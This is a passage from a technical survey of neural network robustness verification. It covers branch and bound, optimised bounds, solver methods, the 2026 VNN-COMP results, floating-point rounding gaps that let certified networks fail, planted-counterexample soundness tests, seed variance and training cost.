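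is then 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds, so with one such ReLU per clause the sum counts the failed clauses. The inputs of a network can also be fractions like 0.5, so the network needs a second output that adds up x − max(0, 2x − 1) over all variables x. This term is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. An input at which both outputs are zero is a solution of the formula, so a verifier that always found such inputs quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly.

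Deciding whether a property holds for every input is the opposite of deciding whether a counterexample exists, and it is coNP-complete. A counterexample is a short proof that a property fails, but no known proof system gives a short proof for every property that holds.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks with four units per layer, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it for such networks with a single input between 0 and 1. Checking the whole interval from end to end can take too long because a layer can fold the interval in half, so 50 layers can produce 2^50 straight pieces. *Fractal Gadgets* also shows that approximating the minimum output is hard. For networks built from a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, it is NP-hard to tell a minimum output of 0 from one of nearly m/8. A fast bound that was always reasonably tight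 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

The ReLUs make the problem hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that without activation functions, verification is a single linear program. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that with ReLUs, a verifier must either run a search that may take exponential time or give up completeness.

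These results all concern the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, which allow up to 2^100 combinations of true and false. Four verifiers solved all 100. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how long a particular network will take to verify.

### Branch and bound

Verifiers call a ReLU stable if the limits on its input show that it is always on or always off in the region, and unstable otherwise. In the small two-input network at (1, 1) with radius 0.5, the first ReLU is stable, but the second is unstable because its input, x1 − x2, can range from −1 to 1.

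CROWN-IBP already used linear relaxation, which replaces an unstable ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. With the upper line h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2 + 1), the lower bound on the margin was 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1.1, which falls to −0.1 at (0.5, 0.5). This bound doesn't prove the property, but the point isn't a counterexample either, since the network's actual margin there is 0.4. The whole error comes from the upper line, which equals 0.5 there while h2 is 0.

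Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 removes the error, because h2 is linear in each half. The margin is at least 0.4 in both halves, as in the earlier hand proof, so the property holds.

Branch and bound keeps a list of unsettled pieces. It repeatedly computes a bound for each, discards the pieces with a positive bound, and splits the rest on another unstable ReLU. With k unstable ReLUs there can be 2^k pieces, or about a million for k = 20, but the search usually needs far fewer because a piece that is proved early never has to be split further. The method is complete because the network is linear on any piece with no unstable ReLUs left, so the exact minimum there is either positive or gives a real violation.

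A verifier can also split the input region, which works well for controllers and aircraft networks because they have few inputs. Li and colleagues describe a common rule that cuts the input with the largest product of width and coefficient in the linear lower bound. In the small network the coefficients are 0.5 and 1.5 and both widths are 1, so the rule cuts x2, say at 1. The unstable ReLU has narrower limits in each half, so the line bounding it fits more closely. The new bounds are 0.07 for the half with small x2 and 0.73 for the other, so this cut also proves the property. Cutting x1 would have given 0.07 and 0.23.

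For a colour photo with 3,072 values, splitting the range of each value in two would produce 2^3072 pieces, so verifiers of image classifiers mostly split on ReLUs instead. With either method the pieces are independent, so a GPU can compute bounds for tens of thousands of them at once.

### Optimised bounds

The two Greek letters in α,β-CROWN stand for two sets of numbers that the verifier adjusts to raise its bounds.

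The upper line over an unstable ReLU is fixed once its limits are known, but the lower line α·z can have any slope α between 0 and 1. The best α depends on what the verifier is bounding. For example, the quantity h2 − 0.5·(x1 − x2) in the small network equals half the distance between x1 and x2, so it is never negative. Replacing h2 with α·(x1 − x2) gives (α − 0.5)·(x1 − x2). Plain CROWN chooses between α = 0 and α = 1, and both give a lowest value of −0.5 in the region. With α = 0.5 the bound is 0, which is exact. α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. Every slope it tries gives a valid bound, so it can stop at any time.

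The β numbers incorporate the splits into the bounds. Suppose the search is working on the half where x1 − x2 ≥ 0, and the lower bound there is x1 − 0.8·x2. Its minimum over the whole square is −0.7, at (0.5, 1.5), which lies outside this half. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting β·(x1 − x2) can only lower the expression within the half, so the result is still a valid lower bound there. With β = 1 it becomes 0.2·x2, which is at least 0.1 everywhere in the square. The verifier can therefore use the constraint without solving a linear program, and it also tunes β by gradient ascent.

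α,β-CROWN can also learn from pieces it has already proved. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe this as inferring cutting planes, which are extra constraints that every remaining violation must satisfy. If the search has proved the piece in which ReLUs 3 and 8 are both on, any violation must have at least one of them off. Adding this constraint tightens the bounds on other pieces.

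### Solver-based verification

An older approach states the whole problem as constraints and passes them to a solver. In mixed-integer programming (MIP), each unstable ReLU gets a switch a that must be 0 or 1. For h2, with z = x1 − x2 between −1 and 1, the constraints are

- h2 ≥ 0
- h2 ≥ z
- h2 ≤ a
- h2 ≤ z + 1 − a

These constraints force h2 = z when a = 1 and h2 = 0 when a = 0. To minimise the margin, a solver such as Gurobi first lets a take any value from 0 to 1. Adding h2 ≤ a to h2 ≤ z + 1 − a gives 2·h2 ≤ z + 1, which is the upper line from linear relaxation, so the first answer is again −0.1. The solver then tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately and gets a minimum margin of 0.4 for each.

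Reluplex and its successor Marabou search directly for a counterexample. Reluplex first treats the input and output of each ReLU as unrelated variables. In the small network, a counterexample has a margin of at most 0, so h2 ≥ x1 + x2 − 0.6. The point (0.5, 0.5) with h2 = 0.4 meets this condition, but x1 − x2 is 0 there, so h2 should be 0. Reluplex tries to repair such mismatches and splits on a ReLU if repairs keep failing. With the ReLU off, the condition becomes x1 + x2 ≤ 0.6, which is impossible because the sum is at least 1. With it on, the condition becomes 2·x2 ≤ 0.6, which is impossible because x2 is at least 0.5. No counterexample exists, so the property holds. Marabou has since added a specialised optimisation procedure and bound propagation, and it divides a query into parts that run in parallel.

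Solvers can handle input regions like the half-space in the gliding-drone rule, but they are slow because each step solves an optimisation problem. A round of linear bounds takes only about as much computation as a gradient. Li and colleagues say that solvers can't make much use of GPUs. Marabou still came third in the 2024 competition on a machine with 64 processor cores and no GPU, but it didn't take part in 2026.

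Albarghouthi divides the field into constraint-based methods, which are complete, and abstraction-based methods, which are approximate. The division is useful for learning the subject, but the leading tools now combine both approaches. α,β-CROWN switches to MIP on smaller networks and uses bounds from α-CROWN to tighten the constraints. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses linear bounds inside a search method borrowed from SAT solvers. When a combination of on and off neuron states leads to a dead end, NeuralSAT records it to avoid trying it again.

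### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. Teams and outside researchers propose problem sets, and a set enters the main track if at least half of the teams vote for it. In 2026 the main track had 24 sets. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Teams could choose 64 processor cores without a GPU, 32 cores with a newer GPU, or 8 cores with an older one.

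The designers of each set choose the time limits, and faster answers earn no extra points. The best tool on a set gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the maximum was 2,400. The 18 problems on VGG-16, a large image classifier, therefore counted as much as 1,080 problems about sentences.

| Tool | Score | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
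| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |

α,β-CROWN lost almost all of its missing points on two sets. One was a set of small vision transformers, where a lower-ranked tool called ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN 123. The other was a set designed to catch wrong answers. NeuralSAT would have finished ahead of PyRAT if rejected answers hadn't cancelled its points on two sets.

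Ladner and colleagues conclude, as in the previous year, that the best tools combine linear bounds computed on a GPU with branch and bound. The teams behind the eight highest-ranked tools all chose the machine with the newer GPU. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses zonotopes, shapes that record how values in the network depend on shared sources of uncertainty. It splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of large ones.

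The most surprising entry is Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came within 3 percent of the winner. It uses most of the techniques described above, including optimised slopes, MIP and a GPU-based search. So how to build a strong verifier is now well understood, though Vibecheck builds on years of published methods.

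Teams could also tune their tools for each problem set, and Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions. Someone who runs the same software with default settings should expect somewhat worse results.

### Networks trained to be verified

One of the 24 sets tests certified training directly. It uses the six image classifiers from the 60,000-check test, which Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP. The table shows each network's results on that test, in percent.

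| Data and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | seven layers | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | seven layers, wider | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | seven layers | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | seven layers, wider | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | seven layers | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
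| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | seven layers, wider | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

At 2/255 the wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but it may still be the more robust of the two, because the verifier left some images unresolved. If all of those images were robust, robust accuracy would be 74.61 percent for the wider network and 72.62 percent for the narrower one.

For the competition, Kaulen picked ten images per network based on how long α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier, had taken to settle them: two took under 10 seconds, two took 10 to 100 seconds, three took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three remained unresolved. This gave 60 problems, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had left unresolved. The time limit averaged six minutes per problem.

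| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 3 |

At least one tool solved 39 of the 60 problems. α,β-CROWN solved all of these except one, for which Vibecheck found a counterexample in about 4 seconds. During the selection, α,β-CROWN alone had solved 42 of the 60 with up to 1,000 seconds per image, slightly more than all the tools together solved with less time.

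No single search strategy is best on every problem. NeuralSAT proved three of the problems in 14 seconds each, while α,β-CROWN needed 65 to 70 seconds and Vibecheck about 240. NeuralSAT was slower or failed on most of the others.

SuperSimple found nearly all the counterexamples but no proofs. Its lack of a GPU may explain some of this, but an attack is clearly enough to find counterexamples for most fragile images, and the search is needed to prove that the others are robust.

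### How training changes verification time

Training affects the search mainly through the unstable ReLUs, because each one can double the number of pieces.

Relusplitter shows the effect in isolation, because it makes stable ReLUs unstable without changing what the network computes. A version of the trick works on the small network. Its first ReLU is always on in the region, so h1 = x1 + x2, which is the same as

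h1 = 2 + max(0, x1 + x2 − 2) − max(0, 2 − x1 − x2)

Both new ReLUs are unstable, because x1 + x2 ranges from 1 to 3. In the original network, after the split on x1 − x2, the half with x1 ≥ x2 had a margin of at least 0.4. In the rewritten network, linear relaxation guarantees only −0.1 there, so the verifier needs a second split. The competition included 120 problems from Relusplitter, some with the original network and some with a rewritten one. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple solved 52.

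The number of unstable ReLUs isn't everything, because some cost more than others. If the input of an unstable ReLU lies between l and u, the upper line is too high by at most

u·|l| / (u + |l|)

This is 0.5 for limits of −1 and 1, 0.05 for −0.1 and 0.1, and 0.09 for −1 and 0.1. An interval that is narrow or barely crosses zero therefore adds little error, and the verifier may never have to split on that ReLU.

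Training on interval bounds reduces both the number of unstable ReLUs and the size of these errors. In the small network, one gradient step on the IBP loss lowered the upper limit of the second ReLU's input from 1 to 0.19, which cut the largest error from 0.5 to about 0.17. A second step made the upper limit negative, so the ReLU became stable and the verifier had no ReLUs left to split.

How easy a network is to verify depends on how strongly its loss pushes in this direction:

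- Ordinary training and training on attacks don't push at all. The verifier could prove almost nothing about De Palma's attack-trained teacher, for example. Logic losses evaluated at attacked inputs have the same limitation.
- Penalties on how fast the outputs change help indirectly, because they keep the weights and so the intervals small. Kaulen and colleagues add a penalty on the sizes of the weights to certified training, since earlier work had found it useful.
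- SABR and MTL-IBP push moderately. Their networks usually need branch and bound, and some images exhaust it.
- Plain IBP pushes hardest. Its networks need hardly any search.

The share of images left unresolved also depends on the radius. At 8/255, even MTL-IBP has to make the intervals nearly exact to certify many images, and only about 1.3 percent of the images stayed unresolved in Kaulen's test. At 2/255, the best settings leave more ReLUs unstable to gain accuracy, and the unresolved share was 5 to 11 times higher.

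A large network can still be easy to verify if the input region is small. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG-16, which has 138 million weights. In some of those problems only one pixel or a few pixels can change, so most of the ReLUs are stable however the network was trained.

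## Checking whether a robustness claim holds

A verifier that is sound in theory can still report "proved" when the property is false, because its code may contain a bug or its arithmetic may introduce rounding errors that change the result. Even a correct proof covers only the network that the verifier analysed, and the deployed copy can behave differently.

### Rounding in the network

The earlier proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers. An actual network computes in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, one too few to store 2^24 + 1, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits and gives the correct answer, 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 is 1 in both formats.

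These errors are usually tiny, but someone who chooses the weights can make them large. Take the small two-input network, add 10,000,000 to the input of its first ReLU, and subtract the same number from class A's score:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 + 10,000,000), score of class A = h1 − 10,000,000

In real arithmetic, the two changes cancel everywhere near (1, 1). The worst margin within a radius of 0.5 is still 0.4, so a verifier that uses real arithmetic still proves robustness. But near 10,000,000 the 32-bit format can store only whole numbers. At (0.98, 0.5), h1 should be 10,000,001.48, and the computer stores 10,000,001. Class A then scores 1 instead of 1.48, while class B scores 0.48 + 0.6 = 1.08 and wins, so the running network isn't robust even though the proof is correct for real arithmetic.

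Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, did the same to full-size classifiers. He tested a certifier that bounds how fast the margin can change as the input moves. It certifies an input if

margin > L · ε

where L is the largest possible change in the margin per unit of distance. (Distance here is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images.) The certifier computes in exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified its code, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

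Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of a handwritten-digit classifier and cancelled the addition in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those images, a PGD search found another ordinary 8-bit image within the radius that the 32-bit network classified differently. Similar changes led to 204 such false certificates on clothing images and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9 percent of the certified images. The true numbers could be higher, because the search can miss violations.

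On the original networks, the same search found no false certificates at the usual radii. They existed only at radii of 0.000002 or less, far below the smallest step in an ordinary image file. In the 16-bit format, they occurred at radii of up to 0.009, which is more than one such step. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for a 32-bit network that one has trained oneself, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source.

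### Rounding in the verifier

A verifier can also fail because of errors in its own arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows how to find inputs that disprove the robustness claims of two verifiers. Szász and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver, a type of program some verifiers rely on. Verifiers that propagate bounds can avoid this problem by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

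Careful rounding makes the bounds correct for the real-valued network, but not necessarily for the network as it runs in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose a unit adds 2^24, 1 and −2^24. A verifier that combines the two large numbers first gets the true sum, 1, as both its lower and upper bound. A 32-bit network that adds 2^24 and 1 first gets 0, which lies outside these bounds. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the rounded result if the verifier uses an order of additions that produces the lowest or the highest value. Finding that order is hard, since there are more than 34 million ways to add up ten numbers. On parallel hardware the order can change from run to run, so the same input can produce slightly different scores.

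An attacker can exploit this gap. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the additions and change their behavior accordingly. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1 in real arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit floating point, so a network can behave well when this sum is 1 and swap its classes when it is 0. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds.

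### Including the rounding in the proof

Murray's remedy is to add an allowance D for rounding to the certifier's condition:

margin > L · ε + D

D bounds how far rounding can move the margin at any input within the radius. In the small network, the margin at (1, 1) is 1.4 and changes by at most twice the largest input change, so with ε = 0.5 the original condition is 1.4 > 1. Without the added 10,000,000, D is close to zero and the input passes. With it, rounding can shift class A's score by as much as 0.5, so the condition becomes at best 1.4 > 1.5, and the certifier doesn't certify the input. Raising L instead of adding D wouldn't work, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

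Some inputs lose their certificates as a result. Murray found that few did, except on the CIFAR-10 network. He recovered most of the lost CIFAR-10 certificates by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, measuring the actual deviations and using them to tighten D. The check takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. He compared it with ERAN, the only other public verifier he knew of that is sound for floating point and has handled networks of this size. In 32-bit arithmetic, ERAN lost most of its certificates on three of five image classifiers because of its rounding allowances, even after Murray made those allowances smaller than they should be. ERAN was also more than ten times slower.

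Murray's certifier covers only fully connected ReLU networks and assumes that every operation follows the standard rounding rules. He proved the theory in the Rocq proof assistant, but the Python program that issues the certificates is not verified.

PyRAT, a tool in the annual verification competition, is described by its developers as floating-point sound on a CPU. They don't make this claim for GPUs, and they chose a machine with a GPU for the 2026 competition. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as another way to make verification hold for the network as it actually runs.

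### Bugs and hidden counterexamples

Bugs are a more ordinary danger than rounding. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to point out that most benchmarks lack known answers to their hard problems.

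They closed the gap by training networks that contain counterexamples known in advance:

1. For each chosen training example, pick a random point near the edge of the region within the radius, and a wrong class for it.
2. Train the network to give that point the wrong class, but only by a small lead of about 0.01, because a larger lead would make the point easier to find.
3. At the same time, train against PGD attacks so that the network is correct everywhere else. To stop old violations from coming back, keep training on those from the last 300 epochs.
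4. Run a much stronger attack, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and discard every planted point whose region yields a violation.

The 26 small networks contained 206 hidden counterexamples. In two of the networks examined, moving a planted point by less than 0.001 was enough on average to restore the right class. Some examples deliberately had no planted counterexample, so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

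With 100 seconds per problem, three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported proofs of all nine false properties of one network with an average-pooling layer, which replaces small windows of an image with their averages. Both tools use the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that each window starts where the previous one ends. The test network's windows overlapped, so the library computed wrong bounds without any warning. The developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of 19 of 20 false properties of vision transformers. The cause is still unknown, though Marabou's developers suspected the connection to the Gurobi solver. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, but neither could handle the transformers.

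The shared bug shows that agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence if they use the same code. SuperSimple, the minimal tool in the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA. No verifier reported a false proof on the ordinary fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, which are the most common kinds. This is reassuring, but a test with planted counterexamples can expose only bugs that its own networks trigger, and the test networks are small, with at most 75 inputs.

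VNN-COMP has included such problems since 2025. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every property in that year's set was false, so any "proved" answer indicated a bug. A tool could have avoided errors on that set by never answering "proved". The 2026 set mixed true and false properties.

### Error counts in the 2026 competition

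Ladner and colleagues list how many of each tool's answers the organisers counted as incorrect in the main track. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v had none. The table shows the counts for the other eight tools.

| Tool | Proved | Accepted counterexamples | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
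| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |

Each incorrect answer carries a penalty of 150 points, which cancels the points from 15 correct answers. NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points on the problems about sentences but lost 12,900 for 86 incorrect answers, so it scored zero on that set.

The last column combines false proofs, which could lead someone to trust a fragile network, with "violated" answers that lack a valid counterexample, which are at worst false alarms. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes many of its errors to a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples, which fits the zero in its row. α,β-CROWN's single error was on a problem that no other tool answered. The organisers accept a "proved" answer unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, so this was probably a "violated" answer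 whose counterexample failed the check. NeuralSAT's other eight errors were all on false properties from the hidden-counterexample set, and could be of either kind.

A count of zero doesn't show that a tool is sound either, since a false proof is accepted if nobody finds a counterexample. SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs from samples and searches, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but the organisers accepted 204 of them. On one set of image generators, SobolBox got credit for nine proofs, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck got credit for eight each. There is a similar question about ACT's lead on the vision transformers. No tool found a counterexample to any of its 200 proofs, but none found one for Marabou's false proofs either, which were accepted in 2023. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the competition results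 don't show whether they are.

The 2026 competition rules for counterexamples are stricter. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the stated region, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for a "counterexample" just beyond the edge. Now the input must lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts, and any tool that answered "proved" gets the penalty. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the other tools keep theirs.

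This tolerance exists because the organisers' own run also rounds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software, and that fixing the software version only makes the outcome repeatable. The rule also uses a floating-point run to check proofs about real numbers. If the organisers ran the altered small network in 32 bits, (0.98, 0.5) would count as a valid counterexample with a margin of −0.08, and a verifier with a correct proof about the real-valued network would lose 150 points.

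### Proofs that a separate program checks

A mature verifier is a large program that runs on several platforms, and according to Komendantskaya, proving all of its code correct is close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it.

Isac and colleagues did this for Marabou. Their proofs rest on Farkas' lemma, which says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can always multiply them by suitable weights and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. For the original small network, splitting on the second ReLU leaves two cases, and neither allows a margin of zero or less:

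- If the ReLU is on, the margin condition is 2·x2 ≤ 0.6. The region requires x2 ≥ 0.5. With weights 1 and 2, the sum says 1 ≤ 0.6.
- If the ReLU is off, the condition is x1 + x2 ≤ 0.6. The region requires x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.5. With all weights equal to 1, the sum again says 1 ≤ 0.6.

The proof consists of the split and the two lists of weights. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that each sum is a contradiction. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou found the weights, so a bug in the search can't make a false proof pass.

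The checker could still have bugs. The first checker was an ordinary C++ program that could make rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote one in Imandra, a theorem prover that computes with exact numbers, and proved it correct there. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

Proof checking adds work, because the verifier has to record weights for every piece of its search. If branch and bound needs a million pieces, the proof contains a million contradictions to store and check. Proof checking is also specific to one verifier, since other tools would have to produce proofs that a checker can read. The competition doesn't require proofs yet, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal. A checked proof still applies only to real-number arithmetic, so the altered network with the added 10,000,000 would pass.

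### The same training with a different seed

A verified rate can be correct for one network and still be weak evidence about the method used to train it. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a four-layer classifier on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They stopped training each copy when it reached 99.4 percent accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes on each of the first 100 test images. They repeated the experiment on detecting frost in photos of the surface of Mars, stopping training at 84 percent accuracy.

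The table shows the average share of images certified and the standard deviation over the ten seeds, in percent, for some of the radii.

| Data | Radius | Average certified | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

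The same networks' accuracy varied by only 0.06 points on the digits and 0.2 on Mars. Le and Cao compare these spreads with the gains of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness that 11 papers reported without confidence intervals, and conclude that such gains are unconvincing.

The warning is fair, but the comparison goes too far. The ten networks were trained with ordinary methods, which aren't designed to make a network verifiable, while several of the 11 papers propose methods that are. Le and Cao didn't measure how much the results of certified training vary between seeds. They also chose radii at which the certified share falls steeply. On the digits, the average drops by 59 points between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, so a network that withstands a radius 0.001 larger than another can score about 30 points higher, roughly the spread they found. The spread also doesn't separate fragile images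 from ones that are only hard to verify.

Results can vary widely between runs when networks are trained for robustness, as in the logic-loss experiments of Flinkow and colleagues. If two methods each had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, the difference between their five-run averages would have a standard error of 18 points, so a real gain of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from noise.

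Picking the best seed leaves every proof for that network valid, but the network's rate on new inputs may be lower. Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves and checked whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 at every radius on the digits, but ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 on Mars. The weak correlation on Mars isn't surprising, because with 50 images per half, chance alone can move a rate by about 7 points, which is more than most of the differences between the Mars networks. A larger test set would show whether any of those seeds were really better.

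### What a report should state

Someone judging a claim of robustness should look for the following in the report, and ask for whatever is missing:

- Clean accuracy on the whole test set.
- The attack-tested rate, with the attack's loss, steps and restarts. The attack should run on the deployed software. If it finds a violation for an input that the verifier "proved", either the proof is false or the deployed network differs from the verified one.
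- The verified rate and the unresolved rate, both as shares of all tested inputs. Leaving out the unresolved images inflates the verified rate, as it did in the 2024 MNIST results. The report should also give the number of inputs and whether the researchers tuned their settings on them.
- The radius, with the type of distance and the scale of the inputs. A change of 0.3 to every pixel of a 784-pixel digit is 8.4 in straight-line distance, 28 times the radius in Murray's test.
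- The time limit per input, with the verifier's version and the hardware, because a longer limit or a faster machine can turn unresolved cases into proofs.
- The number of seeds, with the average and the spread, and whether the published network was the best of them.
- The exact network file that the verifier read, together with the property files. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, lets anyone confirm that the deployed file is the same one. The report should also name the number format and the software that runs the network, since the same file can give different decisions in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

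## Cost and network size

A verified rate depends partly on how much computing time the researchers had available. Training for robustness also takes extra computing time, but the amount is easier to predict.

### Counting the work in training

Ordinary training processes each batch of examples in one round, which consists of a forward pass to compute the scores and the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradients. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues measure the computation needed for robust training in these rounds. Each step of a PGD attack takes one round because it also needs a gradient. IBP takes about two because it passes both lower and upper limits through the network.

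With k attack steps from each of r random starts, the counts are:

| Training | Rounds per batch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| IBP | 2 | 2 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4 | 4 |
| PGD | k·r + 1 | 41 with 40 steps from one start |
| SABR, MTL-IBP | k·r + 2 | 10 with 8 steps from one start |
| Logic loss | k·r + 2 | 602 with 20 steps from each of 30 starts |

For a logic loss, the two extra rounds compute the prediction loss on the original example and the logic loss at the input that the attack found. Flinkow and colleagues needed 602 rounds per batch in their 2025 experiment on handwritten digits, and 4,002 for their drone controller, with 50 steps from each of 80 starts. Training was still feasible because the networks were small and a GPU can process many starts at the same time. All the experiments in that study, about 15 training runs of 100 epochs each, took 26 hours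 and 38 minutes on an A100 GPU and a TPU (Google's chip for machine learning).

Loss fusion makes CROWN-IBP faster for networks with many classes. The original CROWN-IBP repeats its backward calculation for every class, which is too slow for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Loss fusion bounds the loss itself, which is a single number however many classes there are. Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, because the networks performed better without it.

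The next table gives the hours Mao and colleagues needed to train the usual seven-layer network and verify it on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They used an RTX 2080 Ti GPU for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and an L4 GPU for the other two settings, so times are comparable only for the same dataset and radius.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: train | Verify | CIFAR-10, 8/255: train | Verify | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: train | Verify |
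|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.8 | – | 18 | – | 28 | – |
| IBP | 3.3 | 36 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 19 | 1.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 7.5 | 53 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 56 | 3.6 |
| SABR | 6.7 | 44 | 11 | 18 | 31 | 5.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 10 | 75 | 6.1 | 16 | 42 | 1.4 |

The PGD rows have no verification times because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within the limit.

The number of rounds per batch overstates the differences in training time. At 2/255, PGD with 8 steps from 3 starts needs 25 rounds and IBP needs 2, but PGD took only 2.3 times as long. This is probably partly because every method also does fixed work, such as loading and cropping images. The counts track training time more closely when the attack is short. At 8/255, MTL-IBP used one attack step from 3 starts, so it needed 5 rounds where IBP needed 2, and it took twice as long.

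### Epochs and tuning

Certified training also needs more epochs because the radius has to grow slowly. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma trained his certified networks for 160 epochs and raised the radius during 80 of them. The attack-trained networks that served as their teachers needed only 30 epochs. With 10 attack steps, a teacher takes 11 rounds per batch, or 330 rounds per image in total. A certified network with 8 attack steps takes about 1,600 rounds per image. IBP over 160 epochs takes 320, about as many as a teacher.

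Each of De Palma's runs used a single GPU and took from about 5 hours on CIFAR-10 to about 4 days on ImageNet64, which has 1.28 million training images.

Tuning multiplies the training time. Kaulen and colleagues made 300 runs for each method and data set. If each run took 10 hours, as MTL-IBP did in the table, those runs would occupy one GPU for 125 days. They found that half as many runs often came close to the final results, although the results kept improving until the end. They also warn that such evaluations may limit the field to groups with large computing facilities. Someone with one GPU should probably start from published settings and vary only the one or two that matter most, such as the weight α in MTL-IBP.

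### A verification budget

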